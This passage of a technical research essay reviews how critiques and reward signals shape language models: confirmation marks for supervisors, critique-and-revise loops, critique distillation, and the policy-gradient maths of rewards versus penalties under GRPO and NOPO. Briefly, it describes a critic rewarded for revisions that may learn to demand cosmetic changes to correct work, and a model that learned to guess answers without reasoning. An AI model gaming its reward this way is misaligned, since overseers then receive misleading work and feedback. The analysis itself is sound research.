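- the flags, with "correct" beside every other line
- the flags, with unexamined parts marked
- the full proposed format

The version with "correct" everywhere adds no information, so any change it causes comes from the word itself. The version that marks only the unexamined parts would show whether knowing what the critic covered is enough. If it did as well as the full format, the confirmations would not be worth adding.

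The researchers should report acceptance rates for sound and defective programs separately. They should also record how confident supervisors were and how long they spent on each line. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance rate for defective programs from 50% to 40%, they would need about 385 independent judgments of such programs in each group, and more if each person judges several.

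The most important comparison is on lines that the critic wrongly confirmed, which would be blank in the flags-only group. If supervisors who see the confirmation find fewer of the defects in these lines, the mark is discouraging them from checking. The researchers can weigh that loss against the defects that supervisors find elsewhere with the time they save.

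## Written feedback that a model reads and revises from

A critique can help a supervisor judge an output, and it can also help the model that wrote the output improve it. In a critique-and-revise loop, a model answers a question, a critic comments, and the model answers again after reading the question, its first answer and the comments. The comparison with a student works best here, because the model can act on the information in the comments. But unlike a student, the model need not retain any of it. Its weights don't change, so it will tend to repeat the mistake in the next conversation unless the comments are included there too.

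Suppose the model that wrote the grading function receives the flags on lines 6 and 7. It fixes both but also shortens line 2 to `[s for s in scores if s]`, which removes zeros as well as missed tests. The teacher's example of 90, `None`, 60 and 80 now gives the right answer, 85.0, so the repair looks successful. But for 0, 50 and 70, the function returns 70.0 instead of 60.0. A positive annotation on line 2 might have prevented this.

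### How often revision spoils a right answer

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models that reconsidered their answers without any critique or new evidence. Always accepting the second answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), 10 of 28 on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (causal inference).

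If *A* is the share of answers that are right at first, *R* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and *H* the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*)*R* − *AH*.

| Model and task | Right at first | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | −1.1 |
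| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | +25.5 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers (*R*), and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones (*H*). Yet only the larger one lost accuracy, because it had so few wrong answers to correct. Revision raises accuracy only if the model's accuracy beforehand (*A*) is below *R* / (*R* + *H*).

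*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult sets of questions. When the model wrote and answered its own checking questions, it fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and made 7.5% of right ones wrong. With a method that looks up evidence, the figures were 47.1% and 4.5%. At those rates, revision would lower accuracy if more than 84% of first answers were right with the first method, or more than 91% with the second. As first answers get more accurate, revision must therefore spoil a smaller share of right ones to avoid lowering accuracy, if it fixes wrong ones at the same rate.

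None of Zhang's models received a list of defects, so those figures show the effect of being asked to think again. Experiments with real critiques can miss the harm if they give feedback only on wrong answers. *Feedback Friction* (2025), for example, describes three kinds of feedback, from "The answer is wrong!" to a stronger model's comments, all for wrong answers.

### Telling the model what to keep

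The closest thing to a test of marking what to keep is Zhang's comparison of five instructions, which 11 models received for the same first answers on BoolQ. Two instructions encouraged the model to keep its answer, two encouraged it to switch, and a neutral one asked it to double-check. Average accuracy fell under all five. Stronger encouragement to switch increased harmful changes more than helpful ones. The neutral instruction did the least damage, so encouraging models to keep their answers brought no further benefit on average. (The neutral version already told them not to change an answer unless the question contradicted it.)

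OLMo-3-7B answered 533 of 1,319 GSM8K problems correctly before revision. Under a stricter rule that kept the first answer by default, it changed no right answers to wrong ones and corrected no wrong answers.

A positive annotation differs because it protects one part of an answer that has been checked. No published experiment appears to have added such annotations to a critique and counted how many correct parts the model then damaged. A simpler safeguard is to let the model edit only the flagged passages, much as CH-Wang and colleagues had a model rewrite disliked passages one at a time. This would have preserved line 2 without a positive annotation, but some repairs require changes outside the flagged passages.

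Another option is to revise only selected answers. Zhang trained small classifiers to select them using features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising selectively left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, partly because the records aren't enough to confirm that all the test questions were separate from the training questions. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) instead has the model revise several attempts and then vote, so that the other attempts can outvote an isolated harmful change.

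### Compact critiques and fuller ones

A model that revises from a critique can do worse than one that revises without feedback. Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, had seven small and medium-sized models translate sentences from parliamentary records, then revise each translation using scores and comments from evaluator models. Average quality, on an automatic measure, fell from 83.46 to 82.13 after revision. In a smaller test, revising without feedback raised the score by 0.39, so the comments probably caused much of the decline.

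The researchers then had a model rewrite 29,400 of the comments in several styles while keeping the score, the main issue and the recommendation. Compact versions contained little else. Fuller versions also kept the details and qualifications, and the published example of one confirmed that the opening of the translation was right. Revisions averaged 83.30 after compact comments and 80.67 after fuller ones, and compact comments did better in all 42 combinations of translator and language direction.

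Compact comments did less harm than fuller ones, even though the compact comment in the published example was almost purely a list of defects. This is evidence against the idea that models damage correct work because the critique mentions only defects. But the fuller comments also had more explanation and more qualifications, so the result doesn't show that confirming correct parts was harmful. The gap shrank to 1.15 points when evaluators wrote both kinds of comments directly, without a rewriting step. Both results come from automatic scores rather than human judgments.

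### Tone and praise

Liu and colleagues also rewrote comments to sound positive, neutral or negative, and found it hard to change the tone without changing the information. When AI judges compared a sample of rewrites with the originals, 7 of 12 negative rewrites preserved the original critique by a strict standard, compared with 63 of 72 in other styles. One comment gave a translation 95 out of 100 and raised a minor point about style, but its negative version made the whole translation sound poor. If a model revises more after a harsh comment, it may be responding to the worse faults described rather than to the tone.

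No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of adding bare praise to an otherwise identical critique. Researchers could do so by adding a fixed sentence such as "Nice work so far" to critiques of both right and wrong answers, then counting how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right with and without it. There is little reason to expect praise to affect a model the way it affects a student's self-esteem. But a model might treat praise as evidence that its answer is right and become less likely to change it, which would help if the answer was right and hurt if it was wrong.

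Hassell and colleagues observed that models followed critiques more readily when they seemed to come from the user than from a model. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites work by Tsui in which models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they came from outside, with an average "blind spot rate" of 64.5%. An experiment on praise would therefore have to keep the apparent source of the comments the same.

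### What makes a critique useful

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* used language models to introduce one type of flaw at a time into experts' critiques of video captions. A captioning model was then trained on each version, so the results show how useful the critiques were for training, not for a single revision. The scores for captions and critiques measure overlap with the experts' wording. Guessing would pick the better of two captions half the time.

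| Critiques used in training | Writing captions | Picking the better caption | Writing critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' critiques, after a quality check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Experts' critiques, before that check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| One correction removed | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| One false detail added or substituted | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
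| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |

False details did the most damage. A model trained only on captions scored 12.0 for its own captions, so inaccurate critiques added almost nothing.

The version with a correction removed tests false confirmations as well as missed defects, because when a critique made only one point, the instructions were to replace it with a statement that the caption was accurate. Some of the damage may come from those statements. The experts' critiques also included true confirmations, since a correct caption got the comment that it "requires no edits". No version left these out, so the experiment can't show whether they helped.

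A critic can also judge answers well without helping a model revise them. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics critic by imitation, and its verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, compared with 51.8% when the solver judged its own work. But after reading the trained critic's comments, the solver got 15.0% of AIME 2025 competition problems right, compared with 14.5% after its own critiques and 14.4% with no revision. The critic often reached the right verdict through poor reasoning, and its advice was often vague.

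Tang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning. Rewarding the critic for correct verdicts raised the solver's score after revision to 18.5%. A further stage also rewarded the critic for the share of revisions that were correct, and the score rose to 21.2%, though the extra training may account for some of that gain. With a stronger solver, the last stage added 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and nothing on two other sets of problems. The added reward applies only when the first solution was wrong, so the critic gets no extra reward for comments that help the solver keep a correct solution.

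Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, also rewarded critics when their critiques led to better revisions. They compared these critics with others trained to write critiques that an AI judge preferred. GPT-4 scored each revision against the original, giving 1 if it was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it was worse. Averaged over five base models, the untrained critics scored 70.7 out of 100, those trained on preferred critiques 73.3, and those rewarded for revisions 81.0. A critique that a judge prefers therefore may not help the model revise.

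This kind of reward could teach the critic to always find something to change, even in correct work. If an answer is already as good as it can be, a critic that leaves it alone earns 0.5, while one that prompts a cosmetic change can earn 1 if the judge happens to prefer the new version.

### Saving critiques of right and wrong answers

A model can reuse saved critiques on later questions. In Hassell and colleagues' system, a model answers practice questions, receives the correct answers, and writes a critique of each response, whether it was right or wrong. Each critique includes a reason specific to the question and a more general lesson. For each new question, the system retrieves the five most similar cases and adds a summary of advice drawn from all the critiques. Across six models and seven tasks, this raised accuracy by an average of 8.1 percentage points over using no memory and 4.6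 points over retrieving past questions and answers without critiques.

The researchers tested which part of the critique mattered by retrieving only the specific reasons, only the general lessons, or both. General lessons alone did best in one of 21 combinations of model and task. On a ranking task, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 59.2% with specific reasons and 44.4% with general lessons. But no version left out the critiques of correct answers, so their contribution is unknown.

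On one task, NFCorpus, the models had to identify which of two papers a medical article cites, and they were right 86–90% of the time without memory. Most of the saved critiques therefore probably explained why a right answer was right. Retrieving these critiques still worked better than retrieving the answers alone for all six models, by 0.4 to 6.8 points. This gain is consistent with explained confirmations being useful, although the few critiques of wrong answers may account for most of it.

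### Distilling critiques into the model

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques to change the model itself. It first shows that a weaker model's comments can help a stronger one. Qwen3-8B's score on 60 competition problems rose from 71.7% to 75.0% with comments from a critic less than a quarter of its size, which solved only 40.0% on its own.

Some of this kind of gain may come from the second attempt rather than the critique. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, another model scored 61.6% on its first attempt and 72.1% after revising. It still scored 68.3% when the researchers tried to pick the most harmful critiques, using ones that had led it to spoil a right answer where such critiques existed. They did not test revision without any critique, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the second attempt alone.

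Their training method, critique distillation, has three steps:

1. The strong model answers a question, the weak critic comments, and the strong model revises.
2. The researchers keep the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the comment passes a check for relevance and usefulness.
3. They train the strong model, without the critique in view, to give each word of its original answer the probability it would give that word with the critique in view.

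The model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 difficult science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round.

The first part of the filter requires known answers, which limits the method where nobody can check the work. A comment on a correct first answer can pass this part if the revision is still correct, so the training data may include some critiques that helped the model leave correct work alone. But the second part tests whether a comment is useful for revising, and it might reject a plain statement that nothing needs to change.

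## Training on reward: where the comparison with a student fails

Critique distillation changes a model's weights, but it still depends on the words of the critique. In ordinary reinforcement learning, only the reward reaches the policy. A policy that receives only penalties differs from a student who hears only complaints because the sign of the feedback affects the policy much less, as the mathematics of the update shows.

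### The policy gradient

Suppose the policy answers a question with output *y* with probability π(*y*), and that output earns reward *r*(*y*). The average reward is

*J* = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Training changes the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to increase *J*. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction of change that increases a quantity fastest. The rewards don't depend on the parameters, so

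∇*J* = Σ *r*(*y*) ∇π(*y*).

Nobody can list every possible output, so trainers need a form that they can estimate from samples. Because ∇π(*y*) = π(*y*) ∇log π(*y*),

∇*J* = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*).

This is the *policy gradient*. To estimate it, the trainer samples an output from the policy, finds the direction that would make that output more likely, and multiplies it by the reward. A positive reward makes the output more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a reward of zero changes nothing.

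Now add a constant *c* to every reward. The extra term in the gradient is

Σ *c* ∇π(*y*) = *c* ∇Σ π(*y*) = *c* ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The expected update stays the same.

A scheme that rewards correct outputs might give them 1 and give wrong outputs 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward turns it into a scheme that penalizes wrong outputs, giving them −1 and correct outputs 0. If the labels are complete and accurate, the two schemes therefore produce the same expected update.

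Under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard training method, the two schemes are identical, not just equal on average. GRPO samples several outputs for each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight outputs are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, whether the original rewards for correct and wrong outputs were 1 and 0 or 0 and −1.

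The result requires adding the same amount to every output's reward, and rewarding each correct line doesn't do that. Suppose each flag subtracts one point. The grading function, with two defects in seven lines, scores −2, and a repaired version scores 0. If each correct line also adds a point, the scores become 3 and 7, but a repaired version padded with ten harmless lines scores 17. Dividing by length wouldn't entirely solve this, because padding a flawed program would still raise its share of correct lines.

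### Two correct answers and a wrong one

The two schemes can still treat individual samples very differently. Suppose a policy can give three answers to a question. A and B are correct, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and C is wrong, with probability 0.7. (A real language model chooses one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time, but the same mathematics applies to each choice.) The model computes a score for each option, called a *logit*, and converts the logits *z* into probabilities:

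π(*k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ).

With a step size of 1, a reward *r* for a sampled answer adds *r*(1 − π) to that answer's logit and subtracts *r*π from every other answer's logit, where π is each answer's own probability.

| Sampled answer | Probability | Logit changes for A, B, C when rewarding correct answers | Logit changes for A, B, C when penalizing wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | +0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | None |
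| B | 0.1 | −0.2, +0.9, −0.7 | None |
| C | 0.7 | None | +0.2, +0.1, −0.3 |
| Average | | +0.14, +0.07, −0.21 | +0.14, +0.07, −0.21 |

Rewarding a sampled A lowers B's logit as well as C's, although B is also correct. Penalizing a sampled C raises the logits of both A and B. *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts* (2026) describes the useful side of the first effect, a "probability tax" by which rewarding correct responses makes every incorrect one less likely.

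At first, a reward for A lowers B's logit only a little, and B's probability even rises slightly because C's logit falls much further. But if training has brought A to 60%, B to 30% and C to 10%, another reward for A with a step size of 0.1 would lower B's probability to 28.7%.

### Why equal averages can produce different policies

The gap between the logits of A and B grows by 0.07 on average under both schemes. With penalties, it grows by 0.1 each time the policy samples C. With rewards, it grows by 0.9 after each A and shrinks by 1.1 after each B, so the policy moves in large jumps that depend on what it happens to sample. Each jump also changes what the policy samples next, so a few early As make further As more likely, and those are rewarded in turn.

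The difference between penalties and rewards is clearest once the policy has stopped giving the wrong answer, C. Suppose it now gives A with probability two thirds and B with probability one third. Penalties change nothing, because the policy makes no mistakes. The updates from rewards average to zero, but each one still moves the policy toward the answer it just gave, so chance can eventually leave it giving almost only A or almost only B. GRPO avoids this particular problem because it makes no update when every output in a group has the same reward.

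*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied this effect on problems with only a few options. A *baseline* is a number that trainers subtract from every reward, so penalizing wrong answers amounts to rewarding correct ones with a baseline of 1. In one problem, the options had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the researchers compared a low and a high baseline that made the updates equally noisy. Some of the 15 runs with the low baseline settled on the second-best option, while all 15 with the high baseline reached the best.

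In another problem, the options gave rewards of 1 and 0, and subtracting a baseline of −1 made even the worse option's reward positive. Between 5% and 22% of runs settled on the worse option, with more failures at larger step sizes. Chung and colleagues call this tendency to repeat whatever the policy has just done "committal" behaviour. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) notes that reducing it may be a more important benefit of baselines than reducing noise. These experiments used the natural policy gradient, a variant that makes especially large changes after rare choices, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary training.

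### Training on mistakes alone

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested the two schemes on language models. *Positive sample reinforcement* trains only on correct answers, making them more likely, and *negative sample reinforcement* trains only on wrong answers, making them less likely. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems with known answers, then measured the share of test problems it solved at least once in a given number of attempts. Extra attempts help a model less if its answers lack diversity.

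| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Wrong answers, plus correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

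The model trained only on wrong answers matched or beat the untrained model at every number of attempts. The model trained only on correct answers did better on the first attempt, but its answers were less diverse, and by four attempts on MATH it did worse than the untrained model. The AIME figures are less reliable because that test has only 30 problems, so the gap between 43.3% and 53.3% is just three problems.

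The probability of a wrong answer is 1 minus the probability of a correct one, so Zhu and colleagues' two objectives differ only by a constant. The different results must come from how training works in practice. One likely cause is sampling luck. Another is that the researchers divide each answer's update by its length, so a constant no longer cancels exactly.

Performance under negative sample reinforcement also declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of updates. The mixed version in the last row of the table didn't have this problem, although its expected update should be 1.1 times the update from penalties alone.

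#### When the model has nothing better to fall back on

Penalties seem to work well only when the model can already produce good answers. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode switched off. In thinking mode, the model already solved 94.5% of MATH problems on the first attempt. Training on wrong answers alone brought the non-thinking mode to 94.0%, so it mostly brought out an ability the model had before.

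*Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the comparison on mathematics and on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that the models could hardly solve at first. The last column shows results for DAPO, a variant of GRPO that trains on both kinds of answer.

| Model and test | Untrained | Wrong answers only | Correct answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8% | 68.7% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
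| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5% | 36.9% | 35.7% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5% | 1.5% | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 21.0% |

On the logic puzzles, training on mistakes alone achieved nothing. To see why, suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.1%, and two wrong answers have 70% and 29.9%. Penalizing the first wrong answer raises the logit of the second by 0.299 and that of the correct answer by 0.001. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that when a few options hold nearly all the probability, most of what a penalty removes from one of them goes to the others in that group.

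The policy would sample the correct answer only once in a thousand attempts, but rewarding it would raise its logit by 0.999. The average update is the same again, but one success makes the next much more likely. So the commitment to rewarded answers that reduces diversity on familiar problems may be necessary on unfamiliar ones.

This is a problem for *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), which relies on the result from Zhu and colleagues in arguing that negative constraints are structurally superior to positive preferences. The paper argues that errors, unlike good responses, can be listed, and that removing them raises the proportion of correct responses among those that remain. But this works only if the model already gives correct responses a reasonable share of the probability, and on SynLogic neither model did.

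#### Both kinds of sample

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that training needs both correct and wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on either kind alone raised the training reward, but by less than training on both. For a model already trained to reason at length, training on either kind alone harmed the model.

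A third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, failed more dramatically. Trained only on correct answers, it learned to guess the answer without working through the problem. Trained only on wrong answers, it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. *R³L* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the second failure. When most attempts are wrong and there is no strong positive signal, the probability that penalties remove can spread across the whole vocabulary, including tokens that make no sense.

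Tang and colleagues say that the earlier finding about wrong answers holds only for certain models. Training length may also matter, since they trained for 300 steps and Zhu and colleagues had themselves seen long runs go wrong.

Researchers also disagree about whether penalties preserve diversity. A penalty raises the alternatives' logits in proportion to their current probabilities, which *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) calls a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. In the three-answer example, penalizing C raised A's logit twice as much as B's. *SPS* (2026) shows that penalizing an unlikely token concentrates probability on the most likely one. If A had a probability of 0.7, B 0.2 and C 0.1, penalizing C once would widen the gap between A's and B's logits by 0.5 instead of 0.1.

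Experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest that both sides are right about different tokens. Heavier penalties on likely tokens in wrong answers made the model's choices more varied, and heavier penalties on unlikely tokens made them less varied. The researchers then built a method that gives extra weight early in training to likely tokens in wrong answers and unlikely tokens in correct ones. It beat DAPO by 3.3 to 4.6 points on average across five tests, depending on the model.

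### When wrong outputs go unflagged

The equivalence between rewards and penalties depends on complete and accurate labels, which one-sided checks don't provide. On CodeContests, about a fifth of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong.

GRPO effectively treats unflagged outputs as approved. If a check flags 12 of 16 outputs, each flagged one might get −1 and each unflagged one 0. After GRPO subtracts the average and rescales, every unflagged output has a reward of +1.73, including any whose bugs the tests missed. Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), the method for which Xu, He and colleagues measured those error rates, treats unflagged outputs as unlabeled. It penalizes only the flagged outputs and never directly rewards the others.

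The penalty for a flagged output *y* is

loss = (2/β) log(1 + exp(βΔ)), with Δ = log π(*y*) − log π₀(*y*),

where π₀ is the policy before training and β is 0.1. Δ therefore measures how much less likely the output has become. The strength of the push against it is 2/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), which starts at 1 and shrinks as the output becomes rarer. If each token in a 500-token answer becomes about 4% less likely, Δ is about −20 and the push falls to 0.24. A plain penalty on log π(*y*) doesn't weaken in this way. *RIFT* (2026) shows that such a loss has no lower bound, so training can keep driving already tiny probabilities towards zero and damage what the model has learned.

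NOPO also multiplies the penalties for each question by a group weight, which is the share of sampled outputs that the check did not flag. If 4 of 16 outputs are unflagged, each of the 12 penalties counts for a quarter, for a total of 3. If 12 are unflagged, each of the 4 penalties counts for three quarters, which also totals 3. If the check flags all 16, the weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. The method therefore isn't purely negative, because it uses the number of unflagged outputs as a sign that the policy has better outputs to shift toward.

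Across five sets of programming, logic and mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B trained with NOPO solved an average of 52.9% of problems within 16 attempts. The figure was 48.9% with GRPO and 46.9% without training. But the advantage depends on the number of attempts, as the results on CodeContests show:

| Training | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 33.5% | 41.2% | 51.0% |
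| GRPO | 37.2% | 40.7% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 40.6% | 50.5% | 66.9% |

For a user who takes the first answer, GRPO is clearly better. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, NOPO's first attempts were slightly worse than the untrained model's (25.3% against 26.0%). NOPO is more useful when there is a way to pick the right answer from many.

These results come from models trained and tested on the same problems, although training used only the incomplete checks, not the full answers. NOPO also did better on new problems. After training on CodeContests, it averaged 29.5% on three other programming sets, compared with 23.3% for GRPO and 23.7% for the untrained model. NOPO gained little or nothing over GRPO on OlympiadBench, where the check caught only about a tenth of wrong answers, so NOPO had few penalties to learn from.

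#### What leaving out the rewards achieves

Leaving out rewards doesn't stop training from favouring undetected errors. The constant-shift result applies to whatever labels the check produces, so penalizing everything it flags has the same expected update as rewarding everything it doesn't. Suppose a model gives correct answers A and B with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, wrong answer C with probability 0.5, and wrong answer D with probability 0.2, and the check flags only C. Penalizing C raises the logits of A and D by the same amount. NOPO's group weight changes the size of the expected first step for a question but not its direction.

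NOPO avoids large jumps toward any particular undetected error, and that seems to help. After training on CodeContests, the share of wrong programs among those that passed the public tests fell from 20.7% to 16.6% with NOPO but rose with GRPO.

The method's main limit, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge, is that a negative label identifies an output to avoid but not which outputs should become more likely instead. Training could still become unstable, and when it did, they kept the last version saved before the model's choices became too random. They suggest that future methods might extract a partial positive signal from unflagged outputs, for example by comparing them in pairs.

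### What doesn't carry over from students

Three things that matter a great deal in research on students have no counterpart in this kind of training.

- **Self-esteem.** Feedback that threatens a student's self-esteem does little for performance. Rewards can backfire too. Hattie and Timperley cite a meta-analysis in which tangible rewards such as stickers reduced people's intrinsic motivation for interesting tasks (an effect of −0.68). In the policy gradient, a reward only multiplies a direction. Changing 1 and 0 to 0 and −1 would make a student's report look much harsher, but it leaves the expected update as it was.
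- **Choosing how to respond.** Hattie and Timperley stress that feedback isn't necessarily a reinforcer, because a student can accept, modify or reject it. In reinforcement learning, the trainer applies the update, and the policy influences it only through the outputs it produces.
- **Interpreting intent.** People ask what a reward or punishment is meant to tell them. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same message. The policy gradient has no step that asks why the trainer chose a number.

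The last difference can cause trouble when people provide the rewards, because they may teach as if the learner could interpret the rewards. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* reports two experiments with a virtual animal-training task, in which people's feedback fitted a model of communication better than a model of teachers setting rewards for a learner to maximize. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, examines the same contrast.

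A trainer who comments only on mistakes may mean silence as approval, and a student could work this out. An algorithm that treats silence as a reward of zero would ignore the silence, and GRPO would count it as approval whenever other outputs in the group had flags, whatever the trainer meant. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* presents algorithms that infer what a trainer means by silence, and reports that interpreting it correctly can make learning significantly faster. A learning algorithm can therefore take the trainer's intent into account, but only if its designers build in a way to do so.

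### What carries over

According to Hattie and Timperley, feedback helps students most when it corrects a faulty interpretation, and much less when they don't understand the material at all. The results on mathematics and SynLogic show a similar pattern for models. A capable model has better alternatives to turn to when it is told an answer is wrong, while a model that can't do the task has few.

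Training on reward also has a rough parallel to the case for confirming steps that a student got right but was unsure about. A reward raises the logit of a sampled answer in proportion to 1 minus its probability, so it has nine times as much effect on a correct answer with a probability of 10% as on one with 90%. The reasons differ, because confirmation makes a student more confident in an answer, while reward makes the policy more likely to produce it.

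It also matters which steps the trainer rewards or penalizes. If it penalizes the whole grading function, the policy becomes less likely to write lines 2 to 5 as well as the defective lines. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) measured this kind of damage on mathematics problems. The researchers applied a single GRPO update for one question, measured the change in the likelihood of its correct answers, and reset the model before the next question. Some correct answers became less likely or hardly more likely, particularly when the wrong answers to the same question were partly right. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives a similar result, in which the harm grows as wrong answers become more like correct ones.

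Step labels address this, and flags could too if the trainer penalized only lines 6 and 7. A positive annotation on line 2 would be useful if the critic might have missed a defect there, because the trainer could then reward the lines the critic had verified and neither reward nor penalize the unmarked ones.

### Rewards also carry information

A fair objection is that a reward is also information, so a policy differs from a student only in degree. Learning whether an output is correct provides an average of 0.88 bits of information if 30% of outputs are correct, and 0.19 bits if 97% are. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

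All the information that rewards give a policy is in the differences between them. Scoring correct outputs 1 and wrong ones 0, instead of 0 and -1, adds no information, so a complete set of negative labels doesn't bias what the policy learns just because the labels are negative. A critique also loses much of its information when a trainer reduces it to one number. Someone who learns only that two of the grading function's seven lines are defective still has 21 possible pairs to consider, whereas the flags identify the pair and explain both defects.

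A student can use the explanations in a critique directly, but for a policy the trainer has to build them into the update, for example by giving each line its own reward or by distilling the critique.
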